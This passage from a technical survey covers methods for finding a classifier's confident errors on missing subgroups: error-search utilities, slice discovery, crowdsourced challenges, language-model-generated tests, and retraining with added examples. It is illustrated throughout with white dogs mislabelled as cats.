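ratio = errors found / Σ over queried inputs (1 − confidence)

For the 35 errors above, the ratio of observed to expected errors is 1. Ten queries about white dogs at 94% confidence should produce 0.6 errors if the confidence is right, but they produce ten, a ratio of about 17.

The objection is a good reason to compare errors with confidence, but we have to do so separately for different parts of the pool. Suppose a model labels 1,000 animals "cat" with 90% confidence, and 900 are cats but 100 are white dogs. Its overall error rate is 10%, as its confidence implies, yet it is wrong about every white dog. The ratio of actual to expected errors would be about 1 in a random sample of the 1,000, but 10 among the white dogs.

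Maurer and Bennette also found a flaw in the coverage utility. It multiplies by the confidence of the inputs near an error, not the confidence of the error itself, so a search can score well by collecting many low-confidence errors that lie near high-confidence inputs. On all four datasets they tested, checking the least confident answers first achieved more coverage utility than the coverage search did, the opposite of what Bansal and Weld had found. The two comparisons used different image classifiers, and Maurer and Bennette searched 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each dataset, which may account for some of the disagreement.

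Their own utility rewards each error by its confidence, c, and subtracts the average distance from the inputs in the pool to the nearest error found:

utility = Σ over errors found: ln(1/(1 − c)) − average distance to the nearest error

The reward is about 1.05 for an error at 65% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. If the confidence were accurate, finding one such error would take about 3, 20 and 100 queries respectively. The logarithm keeps the search from using all its queries on extremely rare errors. The second term encourages the search to spread out.

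All the searches had similar discovery ratios on the two film datasets, where the models were most overconfident just above the threshold. The new search usually did better on the Amazon reviews and the photographs, where overconfidence peaked at higher confidence. On the photographs, its median ratio was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit search and the least-confident-first search.

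In *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Dong, Zhang and Demartini also found that the coverage search did about as well as checking the least confident answers first. They tested on photographs of cats and dogs, after removing black cats from the training set. They proposed guiding the search with a second model, a network pretrained on ImageNet. This network sorts the pool into two clusters, and the searcher queries the photographs whose cluster doesn't match the original model's label. The searcher then trains the second network further on the oracle's answers and repeats the process.

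This method found more errors than the others, probably because the second network was trained on a much more varied collection and didn't share the original model's shortcut. Even when the oracle gave the wrong label 30% of the time, the method identified about 320 errors, compared with fewer than 200 for the coverage search. But very confident errors remained hard to find. The method's accuracy in identifying errors fell from 81% with a confidence threshold of 65% to 40% with a threshold of 95%.

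### Grouping errors and describing them in words

A developer with labelled data can easily find a model's individual errors, but must still discover what they have in common. Researchers call this task *slice discovery*, where a *slice* is a set of examples that share some property. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as one whose average loss exceeds the overall average by a set margin, and which is as coherent as possible so that people can interpret it. The labelled data must be separate from the training data, because a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, leaving few errors to study.

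Many recent methods build on *Domino*, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed for images and medical signals. It uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for similar inputs. CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, produces embeddings for both pictures and phrases, so a photograph of a white dog and the words "white dog" have similar embeddings.

1. Compute an embedding for every labelled example.
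2. Fit a statistical model that sorts the examples into groups with similar embeddings, similar true labels and similar predictions. A setting, γ, controls how much the labels and predictions count. A higher value separates errors from correct answers more sharply, but makes the members of a group look less alike.
3. Average the embeddings in a group and subtract the average for its most common class. For white dogs labelled as cats, removing what is typical of dogs should leave what is unusual about these ones.
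4. Search a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tasks from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each task had at least one known slice on which the model did badly because the slice was rare, many of its labels were wrong, or the model relied on a misleading correlation. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of rare slices and 41% of correlation slices.

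So it missed nearly two-thirds of the slices that the researchers knew were there. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. On photographs where the errors came from a misleading correlation, as with the white dogs, a much simpler method did better than Domino's grouping. It sorts examples by true and predicted label, which would put all the dogs that the model labelled as cats into one group.

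Later work tries to make the groups easier to understand. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that a region of an embedding space often matches no concept a person would recognise, and extends slice discovery to the tasks of finding and outlining objects in images. *CB-SLICE* (2026) trains a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and derives the label from them. This separates errors where the model got a concept wrong from errors where it got the concepts right but their combination was rare. For example, the model could recognise a dog's white fur and its nose but still mislabel the dog because it had never trained on the two together.

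*ProbeLLM* (2026) also seeks variety, in this case among the failures of language models. Its search chooses each new test question based on the answers so far, within a fixed budget. The utility function rewards finding many distinct patterns of failure and collecting enough examples to support each one. Like the coverage utility, it encourages the search to move on from a weakness that is already well documented.

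### Are the groups real?

*HiBug2* (2025) observes that there is no list of a real model's true error slices to check the results against. It also reports that slices with different descriptions can come from the same fault, since fixing one slice improved accuracy on others that shared part of its description. The number of discovered slices can therefore exceed the number of separate problems behind them.

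If a developer compares hundreds of groups and reports the one with the highest error rate, that rate will usually be lower on new data, because some groups have high error rates by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a check called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the error rates of examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels at random to create *decoys*, which indicate how large a difference chance can produce. A property passes if its difference is large compared with the decoys' and is still in the same direction and at least ten percentage points on examples that the researchers held back.

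Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025, was tested on 160 questions about linked tables. Its error rate was 65% when the answer required a chain of three lookups from a project to its code and 7.5% when it required a single lookup. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it.

The results on two public benchmarks were less clear. SliceLine, an existing tool that searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts, compared with 44% overall. On the long documents of LongBench v2, it found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%, compared with 51% overall. JANUS confirmed none of the properties tested on either benchmark. In one analysis of LongBench v2, the difference in error rate for one property was 36 percentage points in the first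 half of the data but only 5 in the other half.

This doesn't prove that SliceLine's groups were accidents. With so few examples, JANUS would confirm a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. For JANUS to confirm a difference in roughly 80% of trials, it had to be about 36 points on MuSiQue or 46 on LongBench v2. JANUS also gave more false alarms than a standard statistical correction. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern on LongBench v2 in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the standard method. Using more decoys reduced JANUS's rate. The lesson for developers is to test any discovered group on enough fresh data to detect a real difference.

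Researchers can also plant a known fault and test whether a method finds it. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, added two artificial marks to chest X-rays, each more common on images of diseased patients, and trained a model on these images. An audit that used information about only one mark missed most of the differences in accuracy. A simplified version of Domino found them without information about either mark.

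This version leaves the true labels out of the grouping, so a hospital can apply it to new, unlabelled images. Measuring each group's accuracy still requires labels, but a searcher could use the groups to choose which images the oracle should label. On unaltered X-rays, Bissoto and colleagues repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. On skin lesions, they found a group of 738 images, 17 of them malignant, with an accuracy of 5%.

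*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* follows up the X-ray work with significance tests on 22,281 test images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by patient records and image details. In 11 of the 15 discovered groups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images.

The method uses the model's predictions to form the groups, and the group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of images that the model classified as showing an enlarged heart. Its accuracy is therefore close to the share of those positive predictions that were correct, which a developer could calculate without any grouping. The researchers found no recorded characteristic that explained the group's accuracy.

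Other groups are more useful. In one group, mostly men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall, but the estimate is imprecise because the group had few such cases. In another group, where pacemakers were common, accuracy was 76%. Some differences remained unexplained. Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy, and another pair differed by 24 points in the share of enlarged hearts detected.

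The choice of embedding also affects which groups emerge. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on medical images and text, the gaps in accuracy were similar, but the groups were different. Four of the new groups were associated with lung disease, while none of the earlier ones were. The new set also included a group of older patients but none linked to body mass index. A developer who ran only one version would have missed some of these patterns.

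### Estimating the missing records

When hospitals lack the records to explain such groups, a model can sometimes estimate the missing information from the images. CAPRA, which Li and colleagues present in *Beyond Metadata*, is based on this idea.

1. Train models to predict recorded characteristics from an image, such as the patient's age band, the camera or the image quality.
2. Use a small set of images with real records to correct the probabilities that these models give.
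3. On the same small set, measure how much the diagnostic model's accuracy varies with each predicted characteristic.
4. Give the most weight to characteristics that the models predict reliably and that are closely related to errors.

The groups have names from the start, so a doctor can see that a model does worse on, say, blurred images. For the characteristic most closely tied to errors, the predicted groups agreed with the real records 83% of the time on retinal photographs, 82% on skin lesions and 71% on chest X-rays. A method that clusters maps of the image regions the model relied on reached 84% on chest X-rays, but only 37% on retinal photographs and 28% on skin lesions.

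The dominant characteristic was age for the retinal photographs, with a gap of 18 percentage points, and the lesion's position on the body for skin, with a gap of 50. On the retinal photographs, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the data had real records. When Li and colleagues supplied the predicted groups to five existing training methods on three datasets, worst-group accuracy improved in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was a method that already did well on chest X-rays.

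CAPRA can check only the characteristics recorded in the small set. Gaps in that set can also cause errors. If every dog with a recorded colour is black, a model trained to predict colour might learn to predict "black" for anything shaped like a dog, which would put white dogs in the wrong group. Li and colleagues caution that the predictions are not a substitute for real records, and that the method needs testing at more hospitals.

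### When the subgroup is not in the pool

All these methods need examples of the subgroup in the data they search. Domino assumes that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so with the original cats and dogs, its validation set contains no errors to group. An unlabelled pool from deployment is a better place to search, because users may have submitted photographs of white dogs, which the collectors never included.

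A search can still miss rare subgroups. If one photograph in 1,000 in the pool shows a white dog, 100 random queries have about a 10% chance of finding one. The bandit search can improve on this if the white dogs fall into a small group of their own, since it queries every group at least once. If they are scattered among thousands of white cats, nothing directs the search towards them until it happens to find one.

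A deployment pool also contains only the cases that reach the system. Patients who never see a doctor are missing from a hospital's new scans as well as its old ones, so checking more of those scans would not show how the model performs on these patients. Testing the model on them requires examples from outside the pool.

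## Asking people to find inputs that fool the model

People can test a model on examples from outside the pool. Anyone who knows that white dogs exist can photograph one or find a picture online, then check whether the model labels it a cat.

Attenberg and colleagues asked people to look for inputs that fool the model because random checking is slow when errors are rare. In their example, 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and a model correctly classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Of 20,000 random pages, about 20 are hateful, and the model misses one of them. Someone checking all 20,000 would find that page, along with about 1,000 harmless pages that the model wrongly flagged. Checking only the pages that the model labeled harmless would still mean reading about 19,000, which takes more than 50 hours at ten seconds a page.

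Unusual kinds of hate speech are even harder to find by random sampling. If hatred of dwarves accounts for one hateful page in a thousand, a sample of a million pages would contain about one example.

### Paying workers to beat the machine

The Beat the Machine system paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find web pages that a model classified wrongly. Workers earned one cent for every five addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that fooled the model. Trusted judges decided the true labels.

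The first version worked poorly because workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours for a verdict and couldn't tell whether they were doing well. Attenberg and colleagues then had the system show the model's answer immediately. A worker who disagreed with it could submit the page for provisional points, which became money once a judge confirmed the error.

But the workers now mostly submitted the wrong kind of error, harmless pages that the model flagged, because these were much easier to find than hateful pages that it passed. Some also cheated by entering random addresses and insisting that the model was wrong. Attenberg and colleagues then created a separate task for each kind of error. In the task for missed hate speech, the system could immediately reject any page that the model clearly classified as hateful.

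The final change made the bonus depend on the model's confidence. Workers earned the full 50 cents for an error that the model made with close to 100% confidence, and less for one at 75%. The earlier flat rate had given them no reason to prefer a page that the model passed with complete confidence over one that it barely passed.

For comparison, other people checked a stratified sample, with equal numbers of pages from each band of model confidence. This usually finds more errors than plain random sampling because it includes more low-confidence pages. In the hate speech task, the model misclassified 27% of the pages workers submitted and 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, it misclassified over 25% of the submitted pages and 16% of the sampled ones.

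The errors that workers found were also more serious. In a quarter of them, the model had classified an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence, whereas most errors in the stratified sample were low-confidence predictions. This is stronger evidence for the method than the higher yield, since people could also raise their yield by checking only low-confidence pages.

The 27% figure covers only the pages that workers submitted. Workers saw the model's answer before submitting, so they could try many pages and discard those it classified correctly. But the company paid only for submissions, so this is the relevant rate for its budget.

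Attenberg and colleagues also tested whether the errors followed patterns. They trained a new model on some of the pages that workers had found, to separate hateful pages that the original model had missed from harmless ones that it had flagged, then tested it on the rest. If the errors were unrelated, training on some of them would not help with the others. The new model did well, and better than one trained and tested on the stratified sample. Neither model did well on the other's examples, which suggests that the workers' search and stratified sampling find different kinds of error.

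The test shows that the submitted pages had something in common, but the workers' habits could explain part of the similarity. A worker who earns 50 cents for a page has good reason to submit others like it, perhaps from the same website, and such pages would be easy for a new model to learn.

### Showing workers the rule to break

Workers in *Beat the Machine* had to guess where the model was weak. *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) shows workers short rules that approximate the model, as a clue to its weaknesses.

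1. An algorithm that builds decision trees looks for rules that predict when the model will confidently assign an input to the critical class. For film reviews, one rule might be that the model confidently labels a review "positive" if it contains "best" but not "bad".
2. A worker receives a review that fits the rule. If the review is actually negative, the worker has found an error and reports it.
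3. If the review is positive, the worker edits it until it becomes negative but still fits the rule. "The best film of the year" could become "The best part of this film was the end".
4. A worker who can't make such an edit rejects the task.

For the cats and dogs, the rule would be that any animal that isn't black is a cat. The worker then needs an animal that is neither black nor a cat, such as the white dog. A developer might notice the shortcut just from reading the rule. But the rules can use only properties the developer has listed, so no rule will include colour if it isn't listed.

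Vandenhof and Law tested the method on film reviews, food reviews and text messages, after removing a cluster of similar examples from each training set. Its total utility, defined much as Lakkaraju and colleagues define it, was higher than the bandit search's by 67.5% on the film reviews, 32.1% on the food reviews and 68.5% on the text messages. Errors already in the pool and errors that workers wrote both contributed substantially.

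They also ran the task without showing workers any rule. The rules greatly improved the results on two datasets but not on the film reviews, where their precision was only 60.7%. An inaccurate rule can lead workers to write texts that the model doesn't confidently misclassify. Choosing the next rule with a bandit algorithm instead of at random made little difference, so most of the benefit seems to come from the rules and the edits.

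These tests used a logistic regression on word counts, which short rules about words can approximate well. Such rules may describe a deep network less accurately. The edited texts also counted as finds even if no customer would write them, while the bandit search could find only the model's errors on existing texts.

### Comparing what people and models notice in pictures

Editing a photograph is harder than editing a review, and Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, argue that asking workers to produce misleading images is unrealistic. Their method instead uses people's descriptions of existing images. For each image that the model classifies confidently, the method makes two lists of the most similar images, one based on the model's internal features and the other on the nouns in the descriptions. The images whose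 two lists differ most are the most likely to be misclassified. For example, a white dog should stand out because the model's features place it near white cats, while people's descriptions place it near other dogs.

In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on those classes and on aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. Its average confidence was 0.785 when it misclassified images from the missing classes, compared with 0.678 for its errors on familiar ones. Their method then selected 100 images per round to add to the training data. Accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.83 in five rounds when the method added only images from the missing classes. A developer wouldn't normally know which classes are missing, and without that information the method took ten rounds to reach 0.82.

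This second version also found more confident errors than the bandit search when both selected the same number of images. However, the comparison leaves out the work of describing the images. The method needs descriptions of all 1,000 or so test images before it can select any, and someone who writes "an aeroplane on a runway" has already done most of the work of labelling the image. The bandit search needs people only for the images that it queries. Han and colleagues used existing captions, five per image, so they didn't need anyone to write new descriptions.

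To find out why a model gets an image wrong, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) gave workers two tasks in *What Should You Know?*. In one, workers named the objects needed to recognise the scene. In the other, they saw which pixels had most influenced the model and named the objects there. In one example, a model classified a kitchen as a conference room. The objects needed to recognise the kitchen were the microwave, oven, counter and sink, but the model had relied on a chair and the ceiling.

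To test the method, they deliberately introduced faults into models that classify indoor scenes. For example, they removed training images with beds from every class except bedrooms, so the model would associate any bed with a bedroom. They also removed images of kitchens with ovens, so the model wouldn't learn that an oven indicates a kitchen. Workers annotated 300 images from each of two test sets, and the method used their answers to flag similar images as likely errors.

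Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) 31% higher than the bandit search's. Asking people what the model should know, as well as what it relied on, improved both precision and recall by about 5% over asking only what it relied on. Results varied widely between faults. For the bed fault, on one test set, 94% of the flagged images were real errors, and the method found 63% of all such errors. For a fault involving boys wearing shirts, these figures were 10% and 15%.

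This approach may work less well for the white dog. A map of important pixels would probably highlight the dog's body whether the model was using its colour or its shape, so the worker could label the area "white dog" but would not know which of the two had misled the model.

### Google's challenge

*Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) announced a public competition called CATS4ML. Participants searched Google's Open Images collection for photographs that image classifiers would get wrong. Each submission paired a photograph with one of a fixed set of labels, such as "bird" or "nurse", and earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. The organisers wanted unaltered photographs because these, unlike images manipulated to deceive a model, show how models fail in ordinary use.

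In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) started with more than 14,000 image-label pairs submitted by ten people. They removed invalid and duplicate entries, and raters in the United States, Canada and India judged the remaining 10,668. They treated a label as clearly right or wrong if at least 66% of the ratings agreed. By that standard, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous, so many of the apparent errors involved pictures that people also disagreed about.

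Of the 6,564 clear pairs, 72.8% fooled at least one of six models and 10.8% fooled all six. These figures include wrong answers at any level of confidence, so they don't show how many errors were confident. All six models were variants of one design, which makes it less surprising that some pairs fooled them all.

Raters most often blamed visual similarity for the pictures that fooled all six models, such as a bat that looks like a bird. They also blamed unusual depictions in 33% of these pictures and misleading backgrounds in 30%, and a picture could have several causes. Unusual depictions and misleading backgrounds are closest to this report's subject, since an unusual depiction may be missing from a model's training data, and a model can learn a misleading background as a shortcut. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes the benchmark Google made from the submissions.

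Disagreements between raters are a problem for any method that relies on an oracle. For one drawing of a bird, most American raters accepted the label "bird", most Canadian raters rejected it and all the Indian raters were unsure. Parrish and colleagues asked a second group of raters whether the model's answer was correct, instead of whether the label fitted the picture. The verdict changed for 35.8% of the pairs judged both ways, usually between clear and ambiguous. If workers were paid according to such verdicts, their pay would sometimes depend on how the question was worded.

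### Language models as test writers

Language models can write test inputs faster and more cheaply than people. Researchers built HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors, largely from templates, such as "I hate" followed by the name of a group. In an early comparison with HateCheck, *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write messages for 24 kinds of test. A second model discarded messages that didn't fit their purpose, leaving 4,731 of 5,874.

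The generated messages were more varied in wording than HateCheck's, scoring 0.594 against 0.761 on a scale where lower scores mean more variety. HateBERT, then close to the best detector available, was less accurate on the generated messages than on HateCheck's for 13 kinds of test and more accurate for eight. It often missed generated messages that expressed hatred without slurs or swearing.

But templates are a low standard for variety, because they repeat the same sentence with different words filled in. Two of the HateCheck tests used examples that people wrote from scratch, covering slurs that a group has reclaimed and harmless words that resemble slurs. GPT-3.5 struggled to write plausible examples of either. Developers need these tests to find out whether a detector wrongly flags people who use a reclaimed slur about themselves.

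*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared GPT-4-Turbo with people who wrote more freely. GPT-4-Turbo generated questions for two reading tests, DROP (on quantities) and CondaQA (on negation). It also made small edits to questions or passages to test a particular skill. For example, changing which possessions survived a fire tests whether a model understands what "except" applies to. In a blind comparison, researchers often preferred the generated material because it followed the instructions more closely.

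The generated DROP questions were easier for all five models tested. The CondaQA results were more mixed. The CondaQA scores in this table are the percentage of sets in which a model answered the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage.

| Model tested | DROP, by people | DROP, generated | CondaQA, by people | CondaQA, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
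| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

Llama-3.3 had the best CondaQA score on the sets written by people and the worst on the generated ones, so a developer choosing a model by the generated test could reject the one that does best on human writing. However, the scores are consistent with only about 43 sets of each kind, so one set changes a score by more than two points.

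Gill and colleagues didn't measure diversity. They also didn't ask GPT-4-Turbo for questions that would fool another model, so their results concern ordinary test writing. Newer models may write harder questions. People still had to check the answers, and the researchers paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers, about $1.40 each.

Systems from 2026 search for failures more directly. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), one model learns by trial and error to generate questions about images that another model answers wrongly. This method found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative, an automated method called ZeroShot. The failures involved 11 skills that no other method had explored. The questions became more complex during training, and some of the new skills appeared only after the first model had exploited the other's basic weaknesses. A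 search that stops after the first successful questions could miss these later failures.

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) treats testing as an optimisation problem. A language model turns each candidate test into a message, the application replies, and a scoring function rates how appropriate the reply is. The scores guide the search towards messages that produce failures. Beat the Machine similarly used a bonus to direct workers towards the model's worst errors, but here a program sets the score. If that program rates a harmful reply as appropriate, the search will move away from a real failure.

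Other systems organise the failures they find. *ProbeLLM* groups similar failures and compares those at the edge of a group with similar questions that the model answered correctly, which helps to show where a weakness ends. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) presents a system that learns which kinds of failure are most useful for retraining. The paper builds on work in which people wrote difficult examples with a model in the loop, and cites evidence that generated data can rival data prepared by people. But that evidence is about training data, and a good training example need not fool a model.

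These studies don't show whether models or people generally find more varied failures. GPT-3.5 produced more varied wording than templates, and a trained questioner explored more skills than other automated methods, but neither was compared with people who could submit anything they liked. Inputs can also vary in wording without covering different subgroups. For example, a model could describe black dogs in many ways without mentioning a white one.

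### What the searchers overlook

Workers can only submit examples that occur to them. This is less of a problem when they have different knowledge from the model's designers, and the ordinary workers in Beat the Machine found weaknesses that standard tests had missed. But if neither the workers nor the designers have heard of hairless cats, nobody will submit one. Parrish and colleagues recommend that developers recruit data labelers from the communities a model will affect. It makes sense to recruit people from those communities to find failures too, because members of a missing group are likely to know how their cases differ from others.

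Using a language model to search for these inputs doesn't remove this limit. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system in which Claude models wrote the instructions and audited them. The ninth audit round found no defects, but according to the paper, this shows only internal consistency, because the models writing and auditing the instructions could share blind spots. In the cats and dogs example, a model trained on the same photographs as the classifier might never suggest testing a white dog.

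For some kinds of data, workers can't supply the missing examples even if they think of them. An online worker can find a picture of a white dog but can't produce a chest scan of someone who has never seen a doctor. To test its model on such people, a hospital would have to recruit and scan some of them.

Payment also affects what people find. In Beat the Machine, workers submitted mostly harmless pages until the rules changed. The final bonus, like the utility in the bandit search, included nothing extra for finding a new kind of error. CATS4ML participants could choose their labels, and 26% of the valid pairs were for "bird", while "nurse" had 45 pairs. Parrish and colleagues suggest that birds were common in the collection, easy to browse for and familiar to participants. These counts don't mean the models were worse at recognising birds than nurses. A developer who wants wider coverage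 could set a quota for each label, or pay less for finds that resemble earlier ones.

For the same reasons, the number of errors people submit doesn't measure how common those errors are. Suppose workers submit 50 photographs of white dogs that the model labelled as cats. They could find 50 online whether white dogs make up one in 10 of the photographs users send or one in 100,000. The submissions also don't show how often the model is wrong about white dogs, because workers leave out the ones it gets right.

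Once the workers have identified a subgroup, such as white dogs, the developer can measure how common it is and how often the model mislabels it. The developer can estimate the share of white dogs from a random sample of users' photographs, and the error rate from a separate set of white dog photographs chosen without looking at the model's answers. If 2% of users' photographs show white dogs and the model mislabels 90% of those, these errors affect 1.8% of all users' photographs.

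## Adding examples of the missing subgroup and retraining

Once a developer has some photographs of white dogs, the obvious step is to add them to the training data and retrain the model. In the worked example, adding one photograph is enough.

### What one white dog changes

The original collection has white cats at (2, 1) and black dogs at (−2, −1), and training ends with weights in the direction (2, 1), so the model relies mostly on colour. The maximum-margin rule is the shortest weight vector (a, b) that gives every training cat a score of at least 1 and every training dog a score of −1 or less. For the original animals, this means

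2a + b ≥ 1

A white dog at (2, −1) adds a second condition, 2a − b ≤ −1. Together, the conditions mean that b must be at least 1 − 2a and at least 1 + 2a. Any nonzero weight on colour therefore requires a larger weight on shape. The shortest vector that meets both conditions is (0, 1), which ignores colour. A black cat at (−2, 1) now scores 1, and the model labels it correctly although the training data still include no black cats.

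Gradient descent is slow to reach this rule. Each ordinary animal pushes the white dog's score 3 units towards "cat", and the white dog pushes its own score 5 units towards "dog", with each push scaled by the probability that the model gives that animal the wrong label. With 1,000 ordinary animals and one white dog, the score moves towards "cat" until the model is about 99.8% confident about the ordinary animals. If a developer stops training at 99%, the model still classifies the white dog as a cat, with about 94% confidence. Counting the white dog 1,000 times in the loss removes this delay, so importance weighting becomes useful as soon as the data contain one example.

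The example is favourable because its labels are correct and shape separates the classes without exception. If someone labelled the white dog "cat" by mistake, the maximum-margin rule would become (0.5, 0), which uses colour alone. If some dogs had cat-like noses, the developer would need many white dogs to show that shape is the better guide on average.

Real photographs also have more than two features, and one of them may distinguish the added example from all the other photographs. Suppose the white dog is lying on a red sofa, so its background reading is 4, while every other photograph's is 0. The maximum-margin weights are then 1/3 for colour, 1/3 for shape and −1/3 for background. The model classifies this dog correctly only because of the sofa. A white dog on an ordinary background scores +1/3, so the model still calls it a cat, and it still calls a black cat a dog. Adding a hundred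 more white dogs on the same sofa would not change the weights, but adding one on an ordinary background would make the model rely on shape alone again.

### Splitting a deployment sample in two

Fang and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, *generalized importance weighting*. The developer needs a large training set and a small labelled sample from deployment. Its objective adds back the loss that plain importance weighting omits, on cases outside the training support:

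J(f) = α × Σ p_train(x, y) × w(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y) + (1 − α) × Σ p_uncovered(x, y) × ℓ(f(x), y)

Here α is the share of deployment cases that the training support covers, and p_uncovered is the distribution of the rest. The weight w is a case's probability among the covered deployment cases divided by its probability in training. In the earlier example with two equal groups, the training data had no examples of B, so α = 0.5 and the objective is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, which is the true risk. Fang and colleagues prove that the objective equals the risk for all four relations between the supports.

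In practice, the developer has to work out which deployment examples are covered.

1. Train a network briefly on the training data and use it to compute features for every example.
2. Fit a one-class support vector machine to the training features. This method learns a boundary around a single set of points and scores new points by how well they fit inside it.
3. Divide the deployment sample by score into covered and uncovered examples. The covered share is the estimate of α.
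4. Use the covered examples to estimate weights for the training data, and add the uncovered examples directly to the loss.

The four squares from the section on reweighting illustrate the benefit. The training set had 200 points, all on the left, and the deployment sample had just one point in each square. Unlike plain weighting, the generalized method worked even when the colours on the right were reversed, because it could learn the pattern there from the two deployment points. Training on the four deployment points alone gave a poor boundary, so the method needed both sets.

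Fang and colleagues then left parts of three image datasets out of training. The deployment sample had two images per digit for the digit tasks and ten per class for the object images. The table gives accuracy at deployment.

| Method | Odd or even digits, trained on 0 to 3 only | Ten digits, trained on red ones only | 20 object categories, trained on two of five kinds in each |
|---|---|---|---|
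| Deployment sample only | 78.9% | 31.2% | 28.6% |
| Training data, then the sample | 88.3% | 80.4% | 42.8% |
| Plain importance weighting | 80.5% | 39.5% | 55.8% |
| Aligning features by class | 94.4% | 80.1% | 60.9% |
| Generalized importance weighting | 95.2% | 93.9% | 59.7% |

The coloured digits are the closest match to the white dog example. At deployment, the digits were equally split between red, green and blue. A model that recognised every red digit and guessed the others would score 40%, almost exactly what plain weighting achieved. Adding a few green and blue digits raised accuracy to 93.9%.

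The gain on the object categories was much smaller, possibly because ten photographs of otters are too few to learn what an otter looks like, whereas a few green digits can teach a network to ignore colour. The fourth method in the table, which trains the network to produce similar features for training and deployment examples of the same class, did slightly better on the object categories but was less reliable when the training data had other faults. When half of the classes were a hundred times rarer in training, it scored 72.7% on odd and even digits, compared with 91.5% for the generalized method.

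If the first network's features contain only 2 × colour + shape, the one-class method used for the split will probably miss the white dogs, as the distance-based detector did, and count them as covered. They would then influence the weights but never enter the loss. Fang and colleagues simulated such mistakes on odd and even digits with a fifth of the training labels wrong. Moving half of the uncovered examples into the covered set cut accuracy from 94.6% to 89.0%, while moving half of the covered examples the other way cut it only to 94.0%. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore treat it as uncovered. Because the sample has labels, the developer can also move any confident errors into the uncovered part.

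The method requires a sample that follows the deployment distribution exactly and isn't very small, since a small random sample may contain no white dogs.

### How many examples, and when they matter

An early attempt to measure the value of extra examples, *Representation Matters*, fitted a formula for the loss on a group g:

loss on g ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

The training set has n examples, of which n_g come from the group. Only examples from the group can reduce the first term, any example reduces the second, and δ is the loss that remains however much data the developer collects. With the fitted values of p, halving the first term takes a little over four times as many examples from the group for photographs of animals (p = 0.47), but 32 times as many for skin lesions of patients aged 55 and over (p = 0.20).

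If groups differ only in how common they are, the training mix that minimises the *average* loss gives small groups more than their share of the population. With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training set. In experiments with a fixed number of training examples, average loss rose sharply when animals fell below 10% of one training set and when older patients fell below 20% of another. Reweighting helped most when a group was very rare, but it helped less than a better mix of data would have. On book reviews, it increased the loss.

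The formula is a poor guide for planning a particular data collection. It applies only above a minimum group size, which ranged from 50 to 2,500 in the experiments, so it doesn't cover the first few examples of an absent subgroup. The fits are also unstable. In ten trials, the researchers drew 2,500 reviews of history books and 2,500 of fantasy books and used the formula to choose the mix for 40,000 new reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

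In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict whether a subgroup's share of the training data matters. They fine-tuned models on datasets of constant size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. The table gives the fitted change in accuracy on a group, averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines. Random splits of the same data gave changes of up to about one point.

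| Attribute | Data | Change from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | Skin lesions | +12.9 points |
| Mention of sexual orientation | Online comments | +9.4 |
| Patient's sex | Skin lesions | +5.8 |
| Frontal or side view | Chest X-rays | +3.4 |
| Patient's sex | Chest X-rays | +0.4 |
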